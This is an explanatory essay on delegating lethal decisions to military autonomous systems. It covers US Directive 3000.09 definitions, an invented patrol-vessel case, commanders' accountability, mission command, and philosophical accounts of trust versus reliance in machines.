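# Trusting a Commissioned Military Autonomous System: Delegation, Testing and the Commander's Accountability

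## What it means to put an autonomous system under an officer's command

Armed forces use many machines that carry out part of a mission without a person directing each step. Most of them navigate, keep watch or sort images, but some carry weapons and can choose what to fire at. When a navy places an armed machine under an officer, and the officer lets it act on its own assessment, the officer is delegating, which means giving a subordinate or a system the authority to decide something while remaining answerable for the result. Officers have always delegated to other officers, but armed forces have had much less time to work out when it is reasonable to delegate to a machine. An officer who does so needs grounds for expecting the machine to decide well, and if it decides badly, someone has to answer to the people it harmed.

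### When a weapon counts as autonomous

States meeting under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on the basic elements of a definition of autonomous weapon systems only in September 2026, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*. The United States has had its own definition since 2012. The revised version is in the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means using force against it. The 2012 version used the phrase "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision drops the word "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the change barely affects the meaning.

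The Pentagon directive's 2023 definition classifies systems by function. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, makes this point and argues that the definition now needs updating. A cheap quadcopter can meet the definition, while a very advanced crewed bomber does not. Machine learning is not required, so a gun that follows fixed rules about radar tracks qualifies if it picks its own targets. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, so the 2023 wording will probably change.

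Under the same directive, semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may also select a specific group, such as a particular flotilla, but not "any boat of that class". A homing missile fired at a chosen ship is therefore semi-autonomous, even though nobody steers it. A patrol vessel ordered to stop hostile craft in its area is autonomous, because it determines which craft are hostile.

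Everyday discussion more often refers to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. With a human in the loop, a person selects the target or approves the attack before it happens. With a human on the loop, the machine selects and attacks while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can step in once the weapon is active. Outlook India warns that these are not agreed legal classes, and that the degree of control depends on the weapon's design, how a force deploys it and whether an operator can intervene in time. They are also not the Pentagon's own terms. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, pointed out that US policy neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop, and had never used the phrase. The 2023 text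 does not use it either. It sets a looser requirement, that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive defines autonomous weapon systems to include both on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop weapons, and calls the on-the-loop ones "operator-supervised". Supervising a weapon at a distance requires a working radio link. If the link drops, an on-the-loop weapon can become an out-of-the-loop one without anyone having decided that it should.

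### Two meanings of "commission"

The phrase "commissioned autonomous system" can be confusing because armed forces use the word "commission" for two things. One is an officer's commission, the document by which a state gives a person an officer's authority and duties. In the United States, the president grants it. The holder can give lawful orders, must obey them, and can be court-martialed for failing in either duty.

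When a navy commissions a ship, it places the ship in active service under a commanding officer, usually with a ceremony. This changes the ship's status, but the ship itself takes on no duties. Similarly, an armed force commissions a weapon system by formally accepting it into service for stated tasks and within stated limits. Directive 3000.09 uses the term "fielding" for putting a weapon into operational use, as opposed to testing or exercises. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before they are fielded. A system's operating limits are the tasks, targets, places, times and conditions for which the force has accepted it.

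Every autonomous weapon now in use has received acceptance of this second kind at most. No armed force is known to have given a machine an officer's commission, and it is hard to see what doing so would accomplish. A commission imposes duties on its holder, but the directive assigns duties to the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon, and the ethical principles for AI that it incorporates keep the department's personnel responsible for what they develop and use. A commissioned autonomous system is therefore one that a force has accepted into service under the command of a commissioned human officer.

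### The patrol vessel

The following case is invented, though each part of it resembles something that navies do or plan to do.

A navy has an armed, uncrewed patrol vessel that can assess approaching craft and fire on those it judges hostile. Before accepting it, the navy runs 600 trials with civilian craft, and the vessel does not wrongfully engage any of them. The navy accepts the vessel into service and assigns it to a captain, who gradually comes to trust it. During a patrol, the link between captain and vessel fails, and the vessel then judges an approaching fishing boat hostile and sinks it.

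The vessel met the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system from the moment it was activated. The captain was on the loop and could have stopped the attack until the link failed, after which nobody could. Two important questions remain unanswered: why the vessel misidentified a fishing boat as an enemy, and whether any of the 600 trials included a boat that behaved as this one did.

The captain's attitude to the vessel also needs a more exact description than "trust". To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will perform, whatever the reason, as people do with anchors and engines. Trust in the fuller sense adds a belief that the other party is competent and has reasons or commitments that favour the person who trusts it. The captain plainly relies on the vessel, but whether a person can trust a vessel in the fuller sense is disputed. In either case, trust is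 calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the current conditions. A captain whose confidence grew while the link was working may have had well-calibrated trust on most days but not when the link failed.

### Three rules of war

Three of the law of war's demands on attackers bear on the sinking. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions in attack require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call the attack off if the target turns out not to be military.

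Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch explains the first two rules in similar terms in Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. The rule on precautions is in Article 57 of the 1977 Geneva Conventions protocol on international armed conflicts.

The rule of distinction protected the fishing boat because it was a civilian object. Proportionality would have mattered more if the autonomous vessel had correctly identified an enemy craft with fishermen close by. The duty to take precautions is the difficult one for the captain, who could verify nothing after the link failed. Any human checking had to happen earlier, in deciding where to send the vessel, what it was allowed to attack there and what it should do if it lost contact.

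### Blame, explanation and penalty

People who ask who is responsible for the fishing boat may be asking about moral responsibility, accountability or liability. A person is morally responsible if it is fitting to praise or blame them for what happened, which normally depends on what they knew and could control. A person is accountable if they have a duty to explain a decision to someone entitled to ask, and to bear the consequences. A person is liable if they can face a legal penalty or be required to pay compensation.

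Accountability, blame and legal liability can fall on different parties. A board of inquiry can require the captain to account for the loss of the boat and then find that the captain did nothing blameworthy. The state can owe the boat's owner compensation even when no individual has committed a crime. An engineer who concealed a fault in the vessel's software might deserve a large share of the blame but never appear before the navy's inquiry, because the inquiry has no authority over the contractor's staff.

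US policy is clearest about accountability. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises NSPM-11 as saying that commanders at every level remain personally accountable for the obligations the memorandum describes. The captain must therefore answer for what the vessel does, but this does not establish that the captain deserves blame for a judgement the vessel made out of contact. An armed force that confuses accountability with blame may punish the officer closest to the event, whether or not that officer was at fault.

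In Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, Ayeza Areej, a researcher at the Centre for Aerospace and Security Studies in Islamabad, describes how hard it may be to assign blame when a weapon that keeps learning after deployment mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military target. Responsibility could lie with the commander who authorised its use, the operator who activated it, the developer, the engineers who trained its model or the authority that certified it. She argues that the machine cannot bear legal or moral responsibility. If none of the humans can fairly bear it either, the result is what philosophers call a responsibility gap. Areej is mainly worried about weapons that keep changing in service, but the patrol vessel case does not depend on such changes. The list of candidates for blame would be just as long for a vessel whose software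 had stayed the same since its last trial.

### How far delegation had gone by late 2026

For decades, ships have carried weapons that meet the directive's definition. Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that entered US Navy service around 1980, can detect, track and fire on an incoming missile by itself once the crew has set it to do so. The crew may have only seconds to respond to a missile, which is too little time for a person to approve each shot. Directive 3000.09 exempts operator-supervised systems from its special senior review when they defend crewed platforms against objects. The crew does delegate the decision to fire, but only for a narrow set of targets. Few civilian objects approach a warship the way a missile does, whereas a small boat could be approaching a patrol vessel for almost any reason.

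Outsiders cannot be sure what else the United States has approved. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone or would go through the directive's review.

More recent and more troubling claims come from Ukraine. A report on 10 June 2026 claimed that Ukrainian forces had tested drones near Chasiv Yar that killed Russian soldiers without human oversight once switched to a "Terminator mode". The test reportedly took place around mid-2024. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated the claim as unconfirmed in August. Areej traces the details to a Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who said that ten drones lost their communications link and then found and attacked targets with onboard AI. Mykhailo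 Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, has given the claim some support. He told the New York Times that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, and that Ukraine had lately tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Both men speak for the side that flew the drones, so neither account is independent confirmation.

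The evidence is more concrete for a Russian drone that killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) and *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* (Tom's Hardware) relay a New York Times investigation that drew on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and people who had examined the wreckage. Human operators sent the drone towards a particular petrol station. On-board software, trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks, then chose the final aim point. The recovered computer modules were not encrypted, so investigators could read the code that listed the kinds of object the drone was to attack.

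Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, told the newspaper that this was the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone using fully autonomous targeting. But the drone never reached the target it had chosen. It failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. Because the deaths resulted from a flight failure, they are poor evidence of how well such software tells one target from another. It is also debatable whether the drone was autonomous in the directive's sense. Humans chose the station, and one could argue that the software merely picked a point within the target they had selected. The case for calling it autonomous is much stronger if it would have struck any propane tank it recognised. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, written a few weeks after the strike, Tan (2026) treated the lack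 of agreement about what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap in US policy.

The US is clearly moving toward autonomous warfare, though much of what this requires is still only planned. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in April that autonomous weapons would be a "key and essential part" of warfare, as Defense One's *Autonomous weapons will be 'key part' of US warfare* (2026) reported. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The last new command of this kind was Space Command in 2019, according to a Reuters report in the Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

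National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* described the command as still a concept after its announcement. The president can create it under existing law, but its commander needs Senate confirmation and its budget and purchasing powers may need legislation. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that a memo of 30 November set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for a first working capability. The memo's mission statement is about building and sustaining cheap uncrewed systems in large numbers and does not address who may decide to fire.

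Congress has taken up that question but has not settled it. A defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill does not specify what would count as human judgement.

The evidence is weakest for a Joint Chiefs document, reported in June 2026, that supposedly allows fully autonomous systems. The available account is second-hand, from the Russian news site Life.ru, and is unconfirmed. Life.ru reports that the new principles permit a move to systems in which AI initiates action while a human supervises, because the speed of future fighting and the progress of adversaries may require it. It also quotes a Pentagon official as giving an assurance that the technology now in use does not select and strike targets by itself.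 That is not literally true of Phalanx, which does so in its automatic mode. If the quotation is accurate, the official was probably thinking of newer weapons that use AI.

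## Why officers are entitled to trust one another

Suppose the patrol vessel had carried a crew commanded by a lieutenant. The radio fails, a boat approaches, and the lieutenant must judge alone whether it is hostile. Few people would call the captain reckless merely for sending a lieutenant out of reach, since armed forces have always expected junior officers to cope when communications break down. But the captain would still need grounds for trusting this lieutenant with this decision. Some come from the institution that made the lieutenant an officer, and others from what the captain has seen the lieutenant do. Good grounds do not guarantee a good result, so a captain may be fully entitled to trust a lieutenant who then sinks a fishing boat.

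### The officer's commission

An American officer's commission opens with an expression of trust. In a typical example, Missouri Over There's *Newell G. Paterson Commission* (1918), the president appoints a National Guard captain while "reposing special trust and confidence in" his "patriotism, valor, fidelity, and abilities." Today's commissions name the same four qualities. Abilities are a matter of competence, while the other three concern what the officer is committed to and will endure for it. The president is therefore expressing trust in the fuller sense, not just reliance.

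Swain and Pierce (2017), in *The Commission and the Oath*, a chapter of a handbook for US officers, discuss Brigadier General S.L.A. Marshall's 1950 account of the qualities named in an officer's commission: patriotism, valour, fidelity and abilities. Marshall took patriotism for granted, thought that valour stayed unknown until danger tested it, and attributed abilities to individual nature. He prized fidelity most because anyone can choose to be faithful. Swain and Pierce think it unwise to assume patriotism, and they argue that training can improve abilities. On either view, the president is partly making a forecast when appointing an officer. The commission of 1777 named "conduct" where the modern one names "abilities", and a superior can at least observe past conduct.

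In return for this trust, the officer must carry out the duties of the office carefully and diligently, and must obey the president and other superiors who act lawfully. The commission takes effect only if the officer swears an oath to support and defend the Constitution. Neither text lists the officer's duties in detail, but Swain and Pierce draw on the British general Sir John Hackett to explain how they differ from a civil servant's. The officer accepts an "unlimited liability", meaning the state may at any time require service that ends in injury or death.

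The state can also withdraw its trust. The commission President McKinley signed for the naval officer James K. Cogswell was to remain in force only "during the pleasure of the President" (Shapell, 1901).

A commission establishes how other officers should treat a lieutenant they do not yet know. It cannot distinguish a good lieutenant from a bad one, because every officer's commission contains the same words. In *Special Trust and Confidence*, Lejeune (1920), then commandant of the Marine Corps, instructed commanders to give full credit to an officer's statements and to allow the officer "maximum discretion". He also told them to deal promptly and severely with any offence, however minor, because one officer's misconduct endangers the presumption of integrity that benefits all the others. Officers can trust a colleague they have never met partly because the whole corps has an interest in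 punishing those who abuse that trust.

### Mission command

Mission command means giving subordinates an aim and letting them choose the means. It descends from *Auftragstaktik*, a method the Prussian army developed in the nineteenth century after its defeat by Napoleon. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, held that no plan extends with certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. Officers on the spot would therefore know things that headquarters did not, and would have to make decisions before headquarters could learn of them.

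The US Air Force colonel John Boyd described the arrangement between superior and subordinate as a contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent and the superior agrees to leave the subordinate wide freedom in how to achieve it. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, which quotes Boyd, criticises NATO's formula of centralised intent and decentralised execution because it encourages the idea that superiors delegate only execution. Even the rigid Russian style of command does that much. Under mission command, subordinates also decide how to go about the task, so a superior has to trust their judgement as well as their obedience.

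The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) lists seven principles of mission command. *Empowering a Mission Command Climate*, in Small Wars Journal, explains that the Army added competence to the existing six in the 2019 revision. Some of the principles make sense only if trust already exists, some help to create it, and several do both.

| Principle | What it requires | How it relates to trust |
|---|---|---|
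| Competence | Commanders, subordinates and teams can perform their tasks to standard | Produces trust: commanders assess competence and delegate accordingly |
| Mutual trust | Each has confidence that the others are reliable and competent | Is the trust itself, which shared experience builds over time |
| Shared understanding | All hold a common view of the situation, the purpose and the problems | Presupposes trust and produces it |
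| Commander's intent | The commander states the purpose and the desired end state briefly and clearly | Sets limits on what the superior entrusts to the subordinate |
| Mission orders | Orders give the result to achieve and leave out the method | Presuppose trust; in training they also show commanders what subordinates can do |
| Disciplined initiative | Subordinates act within the intent when their orders no longer fit | Presupposes trust, and produces more when commanders see it done well |
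| Risk acceptance | Commanders weigh risks and accept some of them deliberately | Presupposes trust; backing honest mistakes in training produces it |

Subordinates show initiative only if their commander trusts them, and the commander comes to trust them by seeing them show initiative. The Army breaks this apparent circle by starting in training, where mistakes do less harm. Commanders there let subordinates find their own solutions, intervene only to prevent a serious problem, and stand by those who err in good faith. A captain who has seen a lieutenant make a few decisions this way has some basis for judging whether to trust the lieutenant with a riskier one.

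Under the doctrine, subordinates who cannot reach their commander must depart from orders that no longer suit the situation, provided that they stay within the commander's intent. If they are unsure whether to call first or seize a fleeting opportunity, they should act. The lieutenant facing the unknown boat could easily misread this advice, which applies to doubt about whether to wait for permission, not to doubt about whether the boat is a lawful target. The Army also requires its commanders to ensure that soldiers follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, and a lieutenant who fired without resolving that second doubt would be breaking both.

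How much freedom a subordinate should have depends on more than trust. The U.S. Army also has commanders consider the enemy, the level of risk, the rules of engagement and the degree of legal and ethical ambiguity. A captain could reasonably give a trusted lieutenant less freedom in waters full of fishing boats than in an empty sea. There are some decisions the captain should not delegate at all.

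This is doctrine, and practice often falls short of it. As the Army prepared the 2019 revision, General Townsend said that many soldiers found the idea of mission command "confusing or insincere", according to Joint Base Langley-Eustis. Army leaders thought that years of mandatory training had given junior leaders too few chances to lead. The principles are better evidence of what justifies trust between officers than of how often that trust is justified.

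### The grounds for a superior's trust

The captain's trust in the lieutenant can rest on six grounds, which protect against different failures.

An armed force keeps authority from people who are unfit to hold it by turning some candidates away and judging the rest again as they rise. *An Officer's Identity*, published by the Association of the United States Army, treats each promotion as renewed confirmation of the president's special trust. The U.S. Army's *Understanding mission command* quotes General Martin Dempsey, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who called for challenging leaders "to the point of failure" to evaluate their character, fortitude and resilience. Easy tasks would not separate a steady candidate from one who panics under pressure. However, even a severe test only samples how someone behaves, and the lieutenant may face something at sea that no examiner thought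 of.

Common training makes officers predictable to one another. Even a very skilful lieutenant might confuse every other ship in the area by using a private method of challenging unknown boats. Common training also guards against plain incompetence at standard tasks. In large-scale fighting, units may regroup so fast that a commander has no record of a new subordinate to consult. The Army tells commanders to assume basic competence in such cases until they learn otherwise, which is reasonable when the newcomers have studied the same doctrine and use the same professional terms. However, training doesn't protect against a mistake that the school teaches to everyone.

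A well-trained subordinate can still pursue the wrong aim, or follow an order to the letter after it has stopped making sense. Shared understanding of intent guards against both. In April 1864 General Ulysses S. Grant wrote to William T. Sherman that he wanted him to break up General Joseph E. Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's resources for war. He left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan as early as possible. Within days Sherman sent the plan and promised to keep Johnston too busy to send any part of his command against Grant or another Union general, Nathaniel Banks. The reply showed Grant that Sherman understood how his campaign served the others. If Sherman had misunderstood, Grant could have corrected him before anyone marched. The Army calls this kind of understanding perishable, so a captain who explained the purpose of a patrol in spring cannot assume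 that the lieutenant still understands it in autumn.

Officers correct mistaken first impressions, formed from selection and training, by observing each other's conduct. Commanders delegate more to subordinates who have shown both skill and judgement, and soldiers need to see someone's values in action before they base trust on them. A lieutenant who has always had the captain on the radio has shown good conduct only under supervision, which is weaker evidence of how the lieutenant would act alone. The Army therefore wants subordinates to practise initiative before communications fail. The captain would learn more from a few patrols with the radio deliberately silent, followed by a careful review, than from a year of supervised ones.

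The lieutenant also has something to lose. Carelessness could kill the lieutenant and the crew, and misconduct could end in disgrace or a trial. American military law includes offences that only an officer can commit, such as conduct unbecoming an officer. This personal stake guards against negligence and disloyalty when nobody is watching. Swain and Pierce also connect it with the right to kill, quoting the journalist William Pfaff's view that a soldier's warrant to kill is linked to a willingness to die. They add that someone unwilling to go into harm's way is only a technician.

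But the two halves of the stake, willingness to accept danger and liability to punishment, can favor different actions. A lieutenant who fears that the approaching boat is carrying explosives has a strong personal reason to fire early, and the danger to the crew strengthens it. Willingness to accept danger helps the fishermen only if the lieutenant will run some risk for their sake. Liability to punishment protects them more directly, because it gives the lieutenant a reason not to kill them unlawfully. At the level of the state, *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* describes the possibility of convicting a commander as one of the ways courts protect people from arbitrary acts by the executive.

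The captain can also ask the lieutenant for reasons, which exposes a misunderstanding that has so far happened to produce the right action. If the lieutenant held fire last week because the boat was flying a familiar flag, the captain will want to know what the lieutenant would have done without the flag. The Army makes such exchanges routine. Commanders should give their intent face to face where possible, so that subordinates can clear up questions at once, and subordinates should report what they mean to do and then do it unless the commander forbids it. When there is no time or no radio, the captain has to ask afterwards, which is too late to protect the first fishing boat but may protect the next one. Reasons help only if they are honest, and for that the captain depends on the lieutenant's fidelity and on the penalties for lying.

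Even when all six grounds are present, people make terrible mistakes. In October 2015 a US gunship with a human crew attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and 42 people died. Brian Michelson, a retired US Army officer writing in The Strategy Bridge, uses the attack to show that a disaster people would readily blame on machine autonomy can happen without it. The human standard therefore allows for error. It requires reasons to expect good judgement, and ways to find out what went wrong and deal with the person who got it wrong.

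### Whether delegation relieves the commander

A captain is still responsible when a lieutenant gives the order to fire and sinks a fishing boat. *The Commanding Officer* (2002), part of the US Navy Regulations in the Code of Federal Regulations, states, "The responsibility of the commanding officer for his or her command is absolute", except when a competent authority relieves the officer or the regulations provide otherwise. A captain may delegate authority "for the execution of details", but doing so "shall in no way relieve the commanding officer of his or her continued responsibility". The Army also holds that commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility.

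A captain can have "absolute" responsibility for something without deserving the blame for it. Suppose the captain chose the lieutenant carefully, gave clear and lawful orders, checked that the lieutenant understood them, and had no warning of trouble. The lieutenant then kills the fishermen out of malice. The captain is still responsible under the regulation, but it would be absurd to blame the captain for the killings as one would blame the lieutenant.

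The Army's wording supports the same conclusion. Its doctrine makes commanders "solely responsible" for what subordinates do with delegated authority. If this meant blame, the captain would bear all of it and the malicious lieutenant none. But the same doctrine makes subordinates accountable to their commanders for how they use that authority, and elsewhere gives them both the authority and the responsibility to fulfill the commander's intent. These provisions are compatible only if the commander's sole responsibility is something other than blame.

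The way armed forces investigate accidents suggests why officers are entitled to trust one another. Michelson describes how military investigators try to establish whether the harm came from a leader's poor decision, a failure of training, faulty equipment or some other cause. They may recommend changes to the institution, and their findings may lead to the leader's removal or to criminal charges. Sometimes they exonerate the people involved, which would be impossible if the rule that commanders are accountable had already settled who was to blame. The rule determines who must answer for the harm, and the investigation tests that person's answer. Navy Regulations also require ships to keep logs as official records, so the captain's account can be checked against them.

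The captain's duty to answer begins before anything goes wrong. The captain has to choose subordinates, make the intent clear, manage the risks and check on what people are doing. The Army derives the duty to supervise from the duty to answer. A captain who neglects any of this may be blamed for that neglect, but the duty may also carry consequences that do not depend on guilt. The captain of the destroyer USS Fitzgerald was in his cabin when she collided with a merchant ship in 2017, and he still had to answer for the collision. A superior who removes a captain may be withdrawing trust without claiming to have proved a fault, though the removal will understandably feel much like blame to the captain.

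A harder objection is that nobody should have to answer for what they cannot control. The Navy accepts part of this. Its *Charge of Command*, as quoted in the USS Kitty Hawk Veterans Association's *USS Kitty Hawk Commanding Officers*, requires a captain's authority to be commensurate with both responsibility and accountability. Under the rules on harbour pilots, a pilot whom the captain takes on board is only an adviser, and the captain remains responsible for the ship's navigation. In the Panama Canal, separate rules give the pilot control of the ship's movement, and Navy Regulations list this as an exception. So a higher authority can take control away from a captain and shift some of the responsibility with it, but captains cannot shed responsibility by handing control to someone they chose. Otherwise they could escape every awkward decision by delegating it. The lieutenant was out of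 the captain's control when the radio failed, but the captain had decided to send the lieutenant there.

Under the Navy's rule, a captain who delegates remains responsible for the "safety, well-being, and efficiency of the entire command", which does not include fishermen. The captain's duties to them come from the law of war and from the broader principle, which the Army states expressly, that commanders are legally and ethically responsible for their subordinates' actions.

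A captain who wonders whether a machine deserves the trust that a good lieutenant does can look for the same six grounds:

1. Someone with the power to refuse has examined the subordinate and found it fit for this authority.
2. It has had the same training as those who work alongside it, and they can predict what it will do.
3. It understands the purpose of the mission well enough to notice when its orders no longer serve that purpose.
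4. The captain has watched it decide, in conditions like those it will face alone.
5. It has something to lose by deciding badly, and someone can punish it if it does.
6. It can give its real reasons, before acting if there is time and afterwards if there is not.

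## Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

A good engine could meet some of these six conditions. Inspectors with the power to reject it have examined it, and the captain has watched it run. But it has nothing to lose by failing, and it cannot give its reasons. Philosophers have traditionally made a similar distinction between trusting a person and merely relying on a thing. If they are right, the captain never trusted the patrol vessel, even if the captain claimed to at the time.

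### Baier's distinction

Most later writers start from the distinction between trust and reliance that the philosopher Annette Baier drew in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). She argues that we can rely on people by counting on their habits, their fears or motives unrelated to us, but that trusting them means counting on their good will towards us. She imagines a local shop where somebody has poisoned the food. Customers may have to keep buying there, and may count on new security guards to frighten off any poisoner. They still rely on their fellow shoppers after they have stopped trusting them.

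The difference between trust and reliance shows when things go wrong. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had overslept one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were only relying on a habit. Trust, Baier writes, "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that later philosophers have mostly ignored "let down" and treated every breach of trust as a betrayal. Among officers, letting someone down is surely more common than betrayal. A lieutenant who dozes on watch breaks the captain's trust, even though this is not a betrayal like selling the patrol plan.

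Baier also thinks that people trust someone *with* something. The trusted person gets some discretion over how to look after it, within limits that normal people can pick up from cues. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple exceeds those limits, even if she means well. Military delegation fits this description well, since a captain entrusts a lieutenant with a patrol and expects the lieutenant to recognize the limits of the job.

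Good will fits less well, because a lieutenant may strongly dislike the captain and still be dependable, being determined to keep the officer's oath. On a strict reading of Baier, the captain merely relies on this lieutenant rather than trusts them, which seems wrong. Trust in the fuller sense allows for this case, because the lieutenant's commitment to the service, which favours the captain, can take the place of good will.

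### A compass, a dog, a lieutenant and a patrol vessel

Devitt (2018), in *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, describes a sailor who steers by a ship's compass and arrives at the wrong shore. The sailor wonders whether iron nails pulled the needle away from its true reading, which is the right sort of question to ask about a compass. The sailor may be furious, but has nobody to reproach except perhaps the shipwright who used the nails.

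A guard dog is a harder case because it wants things, is attached to its handler, and can adapt. Devitt gives the example of a rescue dog that digs through an avalanche although it has never encountered one, and she counts this adaptability as a higher order of reliability. A handler whose guard dog runs away from an intruder may well feel let down. The dog's attachment gives it a reason of sorts to favour the handler, so the word "trust" is not obviously out of place. But the dog never undertook to guard the building and does not understand why anyone would want it guarded.

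The captain may have known a new lieutenant for only a week, and so have far less evidence about the lieutenant than about the compass. Yet the lieutenant is the clearest case of trust among the four, because the lieutenant has sworn an oath, understands what the captain is handing over, and could warn the captain that the job is too much. The amount of evidence the captain has therefore doesn't determine whether the captain is trusting or only relying.

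The patrol vessel does a job like the lieutenant's. The navy has given it control over the lives of people who approach it, and some latitude in how it treats them. But its failure looks more like the compass's. After the sinking, investigators would search for a cause in the sensors, the software or the training data. They would not ask whether the vessel had stopped caring about fishermen, because it never cared about them. A captain may rightly feel betrayed, but only by a person, such as an engineer who hid a fault.

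### The argument that machines cannot be trusted

The case against trusting machines has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To trust something is to rely on it while crediting it with reasons or commitments that favour the one who trusts.
2. It makes sense to credit something with reasons or commitments only if it can have them.
3. No existing autonomous weapon system can have them.
4. A commander who claims to trust such a system therefore either means only "I rely on it" or is making a mistake of category, by treating a thing as though it were a person.

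The opening premise is about what "trust" means, and many defence writers use the word differently. *Trusted Partners*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, defines trust as confidence that a system's conclusions are reliable and that it can accomplish its tasks. In Baier's terms, this is reliance. An officer who says in a survey that she trusts a system may mean only this, and she is not misusing the word.

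The premise that machines lack reasons and commitments is an empirical claim. The vessel's software contains goals and prohibitions, perhaps including a rule against firing on civilians, and in a sense that rule is the reason it holds fire. But the commitment behind the rule belongs to the people who wrote it. Devitt observes that autonomous systems have no intrinsic care for humans and no drive of their own to protect their reputations. A lieutenant tempted to break a rule can remember having promised to keep it, and the vessel has nothing equivalent. The argument leaves open whether someone could one day build a machine with commitments of its own.

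In 2011 the philosopher Thomas Simpson described a dilemma about using robots in counter-insurgency, where an army needs the trust of the civilians it operates among. He argued that civilians could not rationally trust a force of robots, because robots cannot act from good character. If engineers built robots that could, those robots would have a moral standing like that of soldiers, and there would be no moral gain in sending them to be destroyed in soldiers' place. He also thought that a government that risks only machines gives civilians little reason to believe it will keep fighting until the war ends.

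Simpson's argument is about the fishermen's trust more than the captain's. The fishermen have to decide whether it is safe to sail near the vessel, and they cannot count on its character. But civilians seldom know a foreign soldier's character either. They see soldiers behave properly while superiors are watching, as a selfish soldier would too. They can judge how the whole force behaves and what it does about its mistakes, and a navy can give them evidence of that whether or not its ships have crews. Simpson's point about risk is harder to settle. A navy with nobody aboard its ships can leave more easily, but how people ashore interpret this will depend a good deal on the place and the war.

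It may be permissible to use an autonomous weapon even if nobody can trust it. Simpson himself, writing with Müller in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), defends the moral permissibility of autonomous weapons on the basis of just war theory. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* similarly argues that mere unreliability affects how, when and where a force may use these weapons, but does not support a blanket conclusion about them.

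### Knowing what it will do and knowing why

Another view is that people do trust machines, but differently from how they trust each other. Danks (2016) writes in *Finding trust and understanding in autonomous technologies* that he trusts his computer because he knows how it will function, including when it will break down, but trusts his wife because he understands her beliefs, values and personality.

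In *Trust but Verify*, Roff and Danks (2018) distinguish two types of trust in their discussion of autonomous weapons. One depends only on judging how predictable or reliable something is, so it suits any artefact. The other is interpersonal and depends on understanding the other party's values, beliefs and dispositions. In their slides on the same subject, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they call the first type "thin" and the second "thick". Thin trust means knowing what the other party will do and works only in known contexts, while thick trust extends to new contexts because it means knowing why they will do it. Soldiers need only thin trust in their equipment but thick trust in one another, because battlefield conditions change quickly and training cannot cover them all.

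Roff and Danks consider weapons more advanced than most of today's, which can recognise and respond to changes in context and plan beyond an immediate goal. Such a weapon may do something new even in familiar surroundings, so soldiers will struggle to predict what it will do. They are also unlikely to know why it acts as it does, because ideas such as belief and desire might not apply to it. Roff and Danks conclude that, at least for weapons of the near future, more autonomy will mean less trust.

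That conclusion depends on what kind of autonomy a weapon has. Phalanx is autonomous by the Pentagon's definition, yet its crew can foresee what it will do. The patrol vessel's task is not much more complicated, but the vessel is harder to predict because of the variety of small boats around it, and this would be true even if its software never changed.

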